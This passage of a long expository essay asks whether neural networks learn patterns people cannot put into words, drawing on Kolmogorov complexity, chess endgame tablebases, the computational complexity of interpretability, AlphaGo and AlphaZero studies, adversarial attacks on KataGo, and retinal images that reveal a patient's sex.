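The total is a little over 300,000 bits, less than a third of the table's length. An arbitrary function almost never has a description this short, so the network would almost certainly not have done this well on one.

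A description of that length fills about 75 pages, so the description of a pattern can be far shorter than the data and still far too long for a person to use. Most of those pages would contain raw examples, and the reader would have to carry out the whole training procedure to get an answer. A better description may exist, perhaps a single line, but the calculation doesn't guarantee one.

These arguments support the claim that some patterns have no statement short enough for a person to use. A person could still read and check any entry in the table, so the arguments do not support the stronger claim that humans cannot understand some patterns at all.

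They also do not identify which patterns lack a short statement. Anyone who finds a short program has shown that K is small, but a failed search does not show that K is large. In the 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved that this difficulty cannot be overcome. Suppose a set of axioms allowed someone to prove, for some particular string, that K is greater than 500,000 bits. A program could then check every possible proof in order, stop at the first one that reaches such a conclusion, and print the string. The program would need only the axioms, instructions for checking proofs and the number 500,000, which together take up far less than 500,000 bits. The program would therefore describe the string in fewer than 500,000 bits, contradicting the proof.

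Mathematicians can prove that nearly all functions of 20 inputs have no description of 500,000 bits or less, but they cannot prove this for any particular function. They can sometimes prove that a particular function has no short description of a restricted kind, such as a small decision tree, which is a series of simple questions leading to an answer.

### Chess endings that nobody can summarise

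Chess endings with only a few pieces left are a real example of exact structure without a known summary. An endgame tablebase lists every legal position with a given set of pieces and records who wins with perfect play, often with the number of moves it takes. A program builds the table by working backwards from the end of the game:

1. It lists all the positions and marks those in which Black is in checkmate.
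2. It marks the positions in which White can move to one already marked.
3. It marks the positions in which every legal Black move leads to one already marked.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, moving further from checkmate each time, until it finds nothing more to mark.

The program finds Black's wins in the same way, and the remaining positions are draws. After a capture, the program looks up the result in a smaller table for positions with fewer pieces.

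The chess ending of king and queen against king has fewer than 40,000 distinct positions, counting mirror images as one. In endings without pawns, each added piece multiplies the number by about 60. In 2018, programmers completed the tables of results for all endings with up to seven pieces. There are about 424 trillion seven-piece positions, and their results take up 18.4 terabytes in the most compact version.

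The longest forced win takes 262 moves with six pieces and 549 with seven, if the players ignore the rule that allows a draw claim after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch chess writer, said that a grandmaster understands the moves in the long six-piece wins no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

Experts can fail at shorter endings too. *Human Window on the World* (Michie, 1985) describes a table that Ken Thompson of Bell Telephone Laboratories built for king and queen against king and rook. Thompson had no complete set of rules for playing the ending, so his program worked out all four million positions. In 1977, the grandmaster Walter Browne played the queen's side against the program. Perfect play wins the rook or gives checkmate within 31 moves, but Browne failed to do either in the fifty moves that the rules allowed. He studied the ending, tried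 again and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

Players have extracted some rules from chess endgame tablebases. When each side has a queen and a rook, whoever gives check first usually wins. The tables also disproved a belief, dating from 1851, that a lone knight could hold out against two bishops by setting up a fortress. The grandmaster John Nunn wrote three books based on what he found in tablebases. Such rules help players, but they have exceptions and don't reproduce the tables.

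Programs have learned complete rules for simpler endings. One called PAL learned patterns such as forks and pins as logical rules, and learned enough of them to play king and rook against king correctly. In the early 1980s, Ross Quinlan's learning program produced decision trees that identified certain lost positions in king and rook against king and knight. The trees were correct, but chess players could not follow them. Alen Shapiro later obtained more readable rules through "structured induction", in which an expert first divides the ending into subproblems with familiar names and a program learns a small rule for each. The expert still has to supply the main concepts. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) describes a project that aimed to automate the development of concepts from examples. Nobody has yet found comparable rules for the 549-move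 win.

Even the seven-piece tables, however, are simple by Kolmogorov's measure. The rules of chess and the procedure for working backwards fit into a short program, which would print all the tables if it ran for long enough. People understand this short description completely, but it is no use to a player at the board. Players lack a description that is both short and quick to apply.

A tablebase is also not a learned representation. Programmers wrote the procedure that fills it in, and it gives no answer for a position it doesn't list. It shows that a game with simple rules can have structure that nobody can summarise, but not that a network has learned such structure.

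A network that converses also could not be just a table of this kind. In *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, van Emden and Vellino consider a table with a reply to every possible 50-word message in a vocabulary of 1,024 words. There are 1,024^50 = 2^500 such sequences. Most of them are gibberish, so van Emden and Vellino divide the number by four, but this removes too few. If text compresses to a quarter of its length, as they assume, about 2^125 plausible messages remain. This is around 4 × 10^37, still far too many for any computer to store.

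### Michie's human window

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, used the term "human window" for the range of memory and calculation within which a person can follow a method. In the 1982 paper *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, he wrote that learning programs aim to make information more accurate, more plentiful, cheaper or faster, and that the user should also be able to understand it. He later proposed that a learning program should be able to improve the performance of a human pupil.

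van Emden and Vellino explain the idea with four ways of programming the queen and rook ending:

- a table that pairs every position with its best move;
- a small program that contains only the rules of chess and searches through the possible continuations;
- a set of rules that recommend a move for each type of position;
- a set of rules that choose an intermediate goal for each type of position, combined with a short search for a way to reach it.

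The table needs a great deal of memory and almost no calculation. Reading four million entries at one a second, eight hours a day, would take a person nearly five months, and it would not teach them why the moves work, because each entry gives only the move. The pure search needs little memory, but its calculation grows quickly with depth. If each side had only ten legal moves at every turn, looking three moves ahead for both sides would mean examining a million continuations.

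People can follow the methods in between because the rules group many positions together and the goals keep each search short. An expert might divide the ending into stages, each leading to positions that are easier to win.

van Emden and Vellino also argue that these intermediate methods are the cheapest to run. Storing some results makes a pure search much faster, and compressing a table saves much of its memory for a little extra calculation, but both improvements bring diminishing returns. The least expensive computer that could play the ending would therefore use a mixture of memory and search. If they are right, limited resources push machines towards the same sort of concepts that people use.

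But their argument relies on sketched curves and an idealised computer market, and they did not measure the cost of actual programs. They also accept that even the cheapest real computers can run efficient programs for all the endings in the literature. More importantly, the best mixture depends on the machine. A large network can store far more numbers than a person can remember and perform billions of operations in the time she takes to perform one, so an efficient method for the network may use many more rules, or much longer calculations, than she could follow.

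Michie's idea clarifies that a person can use a statement only if it is short enough to remember or look up and quick enough to apply. Pencil and paper relax these limits, and a computer relaxes them further, but someone who has a computer do most of the calculation is no longer following the method herself.

### How hard it is to find an explanation

Even if a network has a short explanation, someone still has to find it. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, such as the square. No known method meets this standard in every case for NP-complete problems, and most researchers believe none exists. The time known methods take may double with each added input.

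Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied complexity theory to questions about individual decisions. They imagine a journal that uses a program to accept or reject papers. An author whose paper was rejected might ask for the smallest change that would have got it accepted. She might also ask for a sufficient reason, a set of features that guarantees rejection whatever the rest of the paper is like, such as having more than ten pages in very small type. Or she might ask how many possible papers with certain features the program would accept.

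The difficulty of these questions depends on the type of program. A perceptron is a network with no layers between input and output, so it simply adds up weighted inputs and checks whether the total reaches a threshold. A multilayer perceptron has layers in between. For programs with yes/no inputs, the results were as follows:

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
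| What is the smallest change that reverses the decision? | tractable | tractable | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | NP-complete | tractable | believed to be harder than NP-complete |
| Is a proposed reason sufficient? | tractable | tractable | as hard as an NP-complete problem |
| How many inputs with given features get a yes? | tractable | intractable | intractable |

Even checking a reason is difficult. Suppose a network has 50 yes/no inputs and someone claims that ten of them determine its answer. The other 40 can take 2^40 combinations, or about 1.1 trillion, and trying them all at a million a second would take nearly 13 days. With 60 other inputs, it would take more than 36,000 years.

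Better methods can avoid much of this work for many networks, but probably not for all, because a network can imitate any logic circuit. With inputs of 0 or 1, a unit that computes max(0, x + y − 1) outputs 1 only when x and y are both 1, so it acts as "and". A unit that computes max(0, 1 − x) acts as "not". A network can therefore encode a hard logic puzzle, and a method that quickly answered these questions about every network would also quickly solve every such puzzle.

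Barceló and colleagues also proved, under some technical assumptions, that finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6. This fits the common belief that deeper networks are harder to interpret. But Barceló and colleagues do not claim to have found the right definition of interpretability, and their results on decision trees are a reason for caution. People often recommend decision trees because they are easy to read, yet finding the smallest sufficient reason is intractable for decision trees and tractable for perceptrons.

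These questions treat the network as a whole and concern only its inputs. Researchers who study a network's internals often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons that produces some behaviour. A network of 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard such searches are in multilayer perceptrons. Deciding whether a circuit of limited size can reproduce the network's answer on a single input is NP-complete. Finding one that matches the network on every possible input is probably harder.

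Finding the smallest circuit is still hard in a shallow network, and so is finding one close to the smallest. Adolfi and colleagues obtained similar results for finding a small group of neurons that changes the network's answer when researchers switch the neurons off, fix their activations or replace those activations with ones from another input.

Some easier questions are still useful. Once researchers have sorted the inputs into two sets, as they must for a probe, they can quickly find neurons that are highly active on one set and not on the other. They can also find a circuit that reproduces the network's answer and contains at least one neuron it needs to do so. One way is to switch neurons off one at a time until the answer changes, then restore the last one. The remaining circuit needs this neuron but may include many unnecessary ones. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular circuit-discovery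 methods often find circuits of this sort. That would explain why different methods disagree, and why a circuit that works on the test inputs may fail on others.

### Why the worst case may not apply

A problem is intractable in this sense if no method is fast on every instance. The hard instances may be networks built to encode a puzzle, and training may never produce anything like them. Programs that solve logic puzzles often succeed on very large practical cases, although the general problem is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some circuit searches into such puzzles and use the same programs. Researchers have already worked out in detail how one small trained network adds numbers as if on a clock face.

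Adolfi and colleagues write that their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks, but they doubt that trained networks are generally easy cases, because existing circuit discovery methods have given mixed results.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents CircuitLasso, which infers the connections between parts of a language model without changing each part to see what happens. Its running time grows roughly with the square of the number of parts, so the method is tractable. This tractability does not contradict the earlier results, because inferring a plausible pattern of connections is easier than finding the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims instead for automatic circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

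Neither kind of result settles whether people can articulate what a network has learned. A short explanation may be very hard to find but easy to use once found, like the combination of a safe. A computer may also quickly find a circuit of 10,000 neurons that no person could follow. The complexity results therefore may explain why some patterns remain unstated for a long time, but they do not show that those patterns have no short statement.

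The physicist Stephen Wolfram makes a broader argument. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he called a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find out what it will do than to run it step by step. He suspected that this is common even in systems with very simple rules. In "What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?" (2024), he argued that training combines pieces of irreducible computation that happen to work, so we should not generally expect a simple account of how a network works. But a process can be irreducible in detail and still have features that are easy to predict, as Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in "Computational Irreducibility and the Predictability of Complex Physical Systems" (2004). They grouped neighbouring cells of simple grid-based programs into blocks, and found that the blocks sometimes followed simple rules even when the behaviour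 of the individual cells was irreducible. Wolfram accepts that irreducible systems contain such regularities. Explaining a network may require finding only a regularity of that kind, rather than predicting every activation.

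## Observing game-playing systems

Researchers have to examine real systems to find out what a particular network has learned, because proofs about patterns in general cannot show this. Board games are a convenient place to start because the rules determine who won and strong players have spent centuries explaining their moves to one another. The best-known example of a machine going beyond those explanations is a move in a game of Go.

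### Move 37

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. The stones never move, but a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In March 2016, AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

In the second game, AlphaGo played black, and Lee had white stones on the right side of the board, on the fourth line from the edge. On move 37, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line, diagonally above Lee's position. Players call this a shoulder hit. It is meant to hold down an opponent's position before it can grow, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's anniversary article *‘알파고 아버지’가 꼽은 전설의 수 ‘37수’…“알파고 대국, AGI 촉진 불꽃*. Players normally avoided shoulder hits on the fifth line. In classical theory, a stone there is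 too high to fight for territory and too low to build influence, according to *The move that taught a machine to dream*.

Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that almost all the commentators said no human would play AlphaGo's move. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply and went on to lose. He said afterwards that he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine for calculating probabilities, but this move convinced him it was creative.

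AlphaGo included a network that predicted what a human player would do. For this position, it gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Someone choosing at random among the roughly 325 empty points would have been about 30 times as likely to pick it. Most points on a Go board are plainly useless and strong players almost never choose them, so a probability that low is unremarkable. Move 37 was surprising because it was good, even though people would have dismissed it along with the useless moves.

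Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that people first judged AlphaGo's move a mistake and later came to see it as the move that decided the game. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls it a "single creative play", and Google DeepMind credits it with upending centuries of traditional wisdom. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, and in these descriptions neither he nor the company says what AlphaGo had found.

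Lee won the fourth game with a surprise of his own. At move 78, he wedged a white stone between two black ones, and AlphaGo's play deteriorated. IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025) recounts that the team looked for a bug and found none. Google DeepMind also gives the probability of Lee's move as 1 in 10,000. Since Lee found the move anyway, the figure shows that people would rarely play a move, not that they are unable to find it.

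### How networks and search choose a move

AlphaGo combined two networks with a search through possible continuations. According to ITPro's *‘A definitive preview of the AI era’*, Go offers about 250 moves per turn, compared with about 35 in chess, so a program cannot examine every continuation. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, which lets the program concentrate on a few promising moves. The value network estimates who will win from a given position, so the program can judge the position without playing the game to the end.

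The search, known as Monte Carlo tree search, works roughly like this:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves until it reaches a position it has not examined.
2. The policy network assigns probabilities to the moves available there, and the value network estimates the chance of winning.
3. The program includes this estimate in a running average for each move on the path.
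4. It repeats these steps thousands of times and then plays the move it has tried most often.

In step 1, the program picks the move with the highest total of two terms:

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, and P is its probability according to the policy network. N is the number of times the program has searched from this position, n is the number of times it has tried this move, and c is a constant that the engineers choose. The second term shrinks each time the program tries the move, so the program tries other moves too.

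If every move had the same average result, the program would try each roughly in proportion to P. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would get about one trial in 10,000. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, can weigh 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. At that rate, the move would get two or three trials. If those trials suggest a 60% chance of winning, while the usual moves offer 52%, the higher average brings the search back to the unlikely move repeatedly, and it may become the most-tried move on the board.

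A program can play a move to which its policy network gave a very low probability. AlphaGo may have found move 37 this way, by calculation rather than through a concept that people lack.

Search alone would not have been enough, however. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo* reports that AlphaGo evaluated roughly a thousandth as many positions as the chess computer Deep Blue did against Garry Kasparov in 1997. AlphaGo could examine so few because its networks had learned which moves to consider and how to judge the resulting positions. An observer who sees only the move cannot tell how much of the choice came from the search and how much from the networks.

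In later programs, it is harder to separate what the network has learned from what the search calculates. AlphaZero and KataGo train the policy network to match the results of the search, so a move that once required calculation can become the network's immediate choice. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo without search still plays about as well as one of the top 100 players in Europe. Researchers could check whether the network picks a surprising move without search. If it did, the network would have learned something about such positions, but researchers would still have to find out what.

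### Human concepts in AlphaZero

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) was the first systematic study of what a superhuman chess network represents. AlphaZero was trained without human games, so any human concepts in its network must have developed through self-play.

The researchers took positions from 100,000 recorded human games and calculated the value of many chess concepts for each position. The concepts ranged from simple ones, such as whether a player still has both bishops, to broader ones, such as mobility, which measures how freely the pieces can move. Many came from Stockfish 8, a chess program that evaluates positions with rules people wrote, and the researchers programmed another 116 themselves. They then trained a separate probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 layers, at many stages of its million-step training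 run. For comparison, they trained probes on the raw board position and on random numbers.

McGrath and colleagues scored most of the broader concepts with r², which is 1 if the probe predicts perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always guessing the average. For Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position, r² exceeded 0.75 by the tenth layer after 64,000 training steps. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. They conclude that the network looks at least one move ahead within its layers, before any search begins.

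The researchers used a handful of concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win, so they could see when each concept started to matter. Material, meaning the pieces each side has left, became useful at about 16,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility became useful from about 32,000. Control of space came later and counted for less. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those that beginners learn from books. The network adopted standard opening moves between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps.

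Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions by watching games. He received 100 games from each of three matches between successive versions of AlphaZero, and gave his opinion before he saw the other results. He thought the version from 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely, and that the version from 32,000 steps exploited this. The main improvement at 64,000 steps, he said, was in king safety, and at 128,000 steps it was in judging which attacks would succeed. An expert could thus describe much of the difference between these versions using ideas that chess players already had.

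Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, which involve short forcing sequences, before it learned long-term positional play. McGrath and colleagues tested this with 1,000 games from sharp openings and 1,000 from quiet ones for each pair of versions. Counting a draw as half a win, the version from 64,000 steps scored 89.1% against its predecessor in the sharp openings and 87.7% in the quiet ones. The next version scored 70.6% and 67.0%. The differences are in the direction Kramnik expected but small, and the researchers call the evidence circumstantial.

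AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, the opposite of the trend in human chess. In recorded games from before 1800, White nearly always began by advancing the king's pawn two squares, and the entropy of the first move was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, the entropy had risen to 1.87 bits as players explored alternatives. AlphaZero began with all 20 first moves equally likely, which is 4.32 bits, and narrowed them down to about 3.

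Chance also affected which opening moves AlphaZero came to prefer. Black has two main replies to the Ruy Lopez opening: a pawn move that was long the more common choice, and the Berlin defence, which Kramnik made fashionable. The researchers trained AlphaZero four times from different random starting weights. Two of the networks gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave it less than 8%. According to the paper, there is no major theoretical difference between the replies, but someone who had seen only the first two networks might have concluded that AlphaZero had discovered that the Berlin defence was better.

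With an r² of 0.75, the probes left a quarter of the variation in Stockfish's evaluations unpredicted, and for a few concepts they found almost nothing. These gaps need not reflect concepts alien to humans, and some of the errors have an explanation any chess player could understand. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions with the largest errors and found 12 in which the probe favoured White much more than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation rules can ignore a pending capture because its search will deal with it, whereas AlphaZero's network has to take some account of it.

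Every probe needs a concept that people have already defined, so the researchers also tried a method that does not. They broke each layer's activations down into 36 recurring patterns, 720 in all. Some were easy to interpret, such as one that counted how many enemy pieces could move to each square, but the researchers could not interpret most of those in the later layers. They suggest that they may have chosen the wrong number of patterns, that the activations may not line up with squares on the board as the method assumes, or that the patterns may be too complex to understand without tracing how earlier layers produce them.

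The study shows that AlphaZero's network contains information about many human concepts, but not that the network uses it, because the researchers did not intervene on the activations. They explain that doing so is difficult in chess because an experimenter cannot change one concept and leave the others alone. For example, removing a queen that shields its king from attack also puts the king in check. The paper ends by asking whether people could learn something new from such a network. Schut and colleagues took up this question by looking for concepts in AlphaZero that are absent from human games and trying to teach them to grandmasters.

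### How professionals have changed their play

If AlphaGo and its successors had found real patterns, people who studied their moves should have become better players. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. The researchers used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each human move with the chance after moves the program would have chosen. The comparison involved 58 billion alternative game patterns, about 10,000 for every move. They counted a move as novel if nobody had played it before in the same situation.

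Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played novel moves more often, and those moves became more closely associated with good decisions. The researchers suggest that the programs may have encouraged players to abandon traditional strategies and explore.

The measure is limited because a program sets the standard. A player who memorises the opening a program plays most often will score well without understanding it, and the opening may count as novel even though the player did not invent it. An earlier study, *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), found that observing an AI's reasoning seems to improve people's decisions. But a Go program's "reasoning" consists largely of candidate moves, estimated chances of winning and likely continuations, so a player who studies it still has to work out the reasons for the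 moves herself.

A Go teacher argues in *How Go players disempower themselves to AI* that professionals have mostly memorised sequences from a program. According to the teacher's own analysis of the data, all the improvement in their play comes before move 60, where they can reproduce those sequences. After that, when the position is usually unfamiliar, they play no better than before. If they had grasped general principles, some of the improvement should have carried over to later moves.

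That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. One reader of the post suggests that the programs' discoveries may just be easiest for people to understand in the opening. A principle about openings could be general and still not help in the middle of the game. Another reader points out that a move can seem obvious once a program has shown it, just as checking a mathematical proof is easier than constructing one. Players who agree with the program's moves may therefore overestimate how much they have understood.

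According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, ten years after the match, professionals train every day with programs such as KataGo and reproduce the suggested moves instead of developing a style of their own. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, chooses the same move as the AI more than 37% of the time.

In July 2026, Shin played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap, an advantage of roughly 18 points, and won 2–1. In the second game, KataGo began an intricate sequence of a kind that programs have introduced since 2016, and Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, probably mostly from memory. Later, at move 102, he cut a large white group in two, although KataGo calculated that fighting was less likely to succeed than a quieter continuation. Korea JoongAng Daily credits that move with securing his advantage.

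The game shows a professional going beyond what he had memorised, but one game cannot refute the teacher's claim about thousands of players. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, said in The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) that without ten years of learning from AI, even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult. Shin himself said before the match that beating AI in an even game was currently impossible, according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

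The changes in professional play indicate that people can use at least some of what the programs have found. They are much weaker evidence that people can articulate it, because a player can memorise a sequence, or develop a feeling for when it works, without being able to state a rule.

### The encircling attack on KataGo

KataGo is almost certainly stronger than any human in ordinary play. An earlier program, ELF OpenGo, won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo and has since improved. Wang and colleagues nevertheless beat KataGo with a program that plays Go badly.

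The researchers trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo and learn only from its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Training the attacker took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, the first successful attacker got it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing in such positions and trained a new attacker.

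The new attacker built a small group of stones and let KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones formed a ring, which the attacker gradually encircled from outside. KataGo failed to rescue its stones while it still could, and the attacker captured the whole ring, which usually decided the game. Human experts learned the strategy and, without help from a computer, used it to beat KataGo and several other superhuman programs.

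KataGo's developer then added examples of such attacks to its training. Researchers adapted their attackers to the improved versions and beat those too (*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, 2024). The win rates below are for the encircling attack, with different attackers in the last two rows.

| Version of KataGo | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original, prevented from passing too early | no search | 100% |
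| Original, prevented from passing too early | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Original | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| December 2023, after training against attacks | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after further training | 65,536 | 56% |

Both search and further training made the attack less successful, but neither removed the weakness. Wang and colleagues estimate that the original version, when it searches 4,096 positions per move, is already much stronger than the best human players. Yet amateurs can beat the attacker, because anyone who sees that the ring is in danger can easily counter the strategy.

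KataGo may judge whether a group of stones is safe by some regularity that coincides with safety in the positions that arise when it plays against itself, but not in positions with large rings. A person who understands safety in Go applies the idea to a ring as readily as to a line. An observer who watched KataGo's normal games would naturally credit it with the same understanding, because it defends its own groups and attacks its opponents' with superhuman skill. In Harding's terms, the network might instead be misrepresenting the ring as safe. It would still have a representation, but not quite of safety as the observer understood it.

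If observers can be wrong about whether KataGo has learned a concept that every amateur understands, they have even less reason to trust their impressions about concepts that people cannot name. Still, despite its weakness in one kind of position, KataGo's good moves win games against professionals, which is strong evidence that those moves exploit something real about Go.

However, winning games does not establish that a program represents the structure it exploits. An observer who saw only the moves of a chess tablebase could credit it with deep concepts, although it just looks up results. Expert surprise is also poor evidence that a pattern cannot be put into words. The commentators on move 37 were reacting live to a move they had never expected. In a fairer test, they would have months and access to the program's analysis to write a rule for when a shoulder hit on the fifth line works,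 and other players would then try the rule in new positions.

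## Medical image models that predict what doctors cannot see

Medical researchers have to take the right answers from patients' records, whereas the rules of Go determine who won a game. A network trained on those records may learn about the human body or about the hospitals that collected the images. Still, researchers can often check a prediction against a known fact about the patient, such as age or sex, even if no doctor can find a sign of it in the image.

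### Sex from photographs of the retina

A fundus photograph is taken through the pupil and shows the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It shows the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels that branch out from the disc. It also shows the macula, the area responsible for sharp vision, and the fovea at its centre. Ophthalmologists use these photographs to diagnose eye disease, but they had never learned to tell a man's retina from a woman's.

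In 2018, Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google published "Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs via Deep Learning". They were mainly interested in heart disease, and trained a network on about 1.8 million retinal photographs from UK Biobank, a British health study, and EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. The network estimated patients' ages with an average error of 3.26 years and identified their sex with an AUC of 0.97.

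AUC stands for "area under the curve" and measures how well a set of scores separates two groups. Suppose a network gives each photograph a score that should be higher for men. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen man scores higher than a randomly chosen woman. If two men score 0.9 and 0.4 and two women score 0.6 and 0.2, the man scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Accuracy, by contrast, is the share of individual photographs that the network classifies correctly.

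Other groups soon obtained similar results. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network without writing any code, by giving 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to an automated Google service. The network reached an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5% of new UK Biobank photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs taken with a different camera at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London.

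Eye disease seems to explain most of this fall, although a fall like this can also be a sign that a network relies on a shortcut. The network correctly classified only 69.4% of the 108 Moorfields photographs in which disease had affected the fovea. Its accuracy on the other 144 was 85.4%, nearly as high as on UK Biobank. Men and women were about equally likely to have a diseased fovea, so the network probably lost some of the information it needed when disease changed that area.

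The signal also appears in people of other ancestry. *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning* (Betzler, Yang and colleagues, 2021) used 172,170 photographs of 9,956 Malay, Chinese and Indian adults in Singapore. The model's AUC was 0.87 for single photographs and 0.94 for individual people, but only 0.69 on 649 photographs that did not include the optic disc. The disc therefore seems to matter a great deal, although the rest of the retina also contains some information.

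Three-dimensional scans of the retina may be better than photographs for identifying a person's sex. A review by Wong, O'Byrne and colleagues (2024), *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, includes a Swiss study in which networks identified sex with an AUC of 0.80 from photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans. Part of the difference between the sexes may therefore lie in the thickness of the retina's layers, which photographs show poorly.

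### The search for features that people can use

Poplin and colleagues made heat maps of the areas that most influenced their network. The maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and the macula, but a heat map can't show which feature of the optic disc matters. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) reports that ophthalmologists' guesses ranged from the thickness of the optic nerve head to traces of mascara. If the network relied on mascara, tests at other hospitals might never expose the shortcut, because women wear mascara in both London and Singapore.

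Dieck and colleagues trained their own network to predict sex from retinal photographs in UK Biobank, with an accuracy of 82.9%, and used it to test a biological explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each of their cells switches one off at random. A woman's retina is therefore a patchwork of cells that use different X chromosomes, and a network might detect this patchwork. Women with Turner syndrome usually have only one X chromosome and so have no patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 people with the syndrome as female, so it must have been relying mainly on something other than the patchwork.

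To find out what the network used to predict sex, the researchers covered a small part of a photograph with a grey square, recorded how the network's score changed, and repeated this across the whole picture for each of 120 photographs. Covering the area around the optic disc changed the score strongly in about 80% of them, and covering the fovea, the centre of the macula, did so in about half. The researchers then marked the disc and the fovea in 15,000 photographs, but the size of these areas and the distance between them did not distinguish the sexes. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified confidently, they noticed that the angles between the main blood vessels tended to differ between the sexes.

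Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues had already identified the vessel angles without a network, in a 2020 paper that Dieck and colleagues were responding to. They took measurements that eye specialists already knew how to make and combined them in a statistical formula with an AUC of 0.78. Women tended to have more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the fovea, and a greener colour around the disc.

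Dieck and colleagues did not find the colour difference, probably because they had adjusted the contrast of their photographs before training. Networks trained on the original and the adjusted photographs made predictions that overlapped surprisingly little. This suggests that colour carries information about sex, and that a network can also use other cues when colour is less useful.

Dieck and colleagues also tested whether people could use the vessel angles. In an online quiz, 210 people, including some ophthalmologists, read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and then classified 50 more. The average score was 54%, which was better than guessing but far below the network's 82.9%. Ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else, though a few people scored around 70%. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network also uses features that are unknown "or even unconceivable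 to us". The quiz supports the claim that these features are unknown, but not that they are inconceivable, because it tested whether people could quickly learn a few suggested features, not whether a better description exists.

Measurements can help people tell male from female retinas better than a quick tutorial can. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, describe a formula that combines 42 measurements of vessel angles, disc shape and colour into an index from 0 (masculine) to 1 (feminine). They applied it to 1,653 healthy eyes of people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima. The index averaged 0.35 for men and 0.64 for women. In earlier work on people over 40, the same approach separated the sexes with a score of 80.4%, apparently an AUC. They accept that the measurements may miss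 part of the difference that networks detect.

Other people can apply this formula without the network, but they need software to take the measurements and could not do the sum in their heads. The formula also fails when the image is unclear, and Yamashita and colleagues had to exclude 555 of 2,208 normal eyes because they could not measure them.

Some evidence suggests that the formula tracks biology. It was correct for 56.3% of schoolchildren at an average age of 8.5 and for 73.1% at 11.5, which would make sense if sex hormones affect the retina. In both sexes, eyes with a more masculine index also tend to be longer from front to back, so the index may partly measure eye size. The medical value of the index is uncertain. Women with high blood pressure or diabetes had a more feminine index than other women, but when Yamashita and colleagues considered all the factors together, only sex was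 significantly related to the index.

### Teaching ophthalmologists to see the difference

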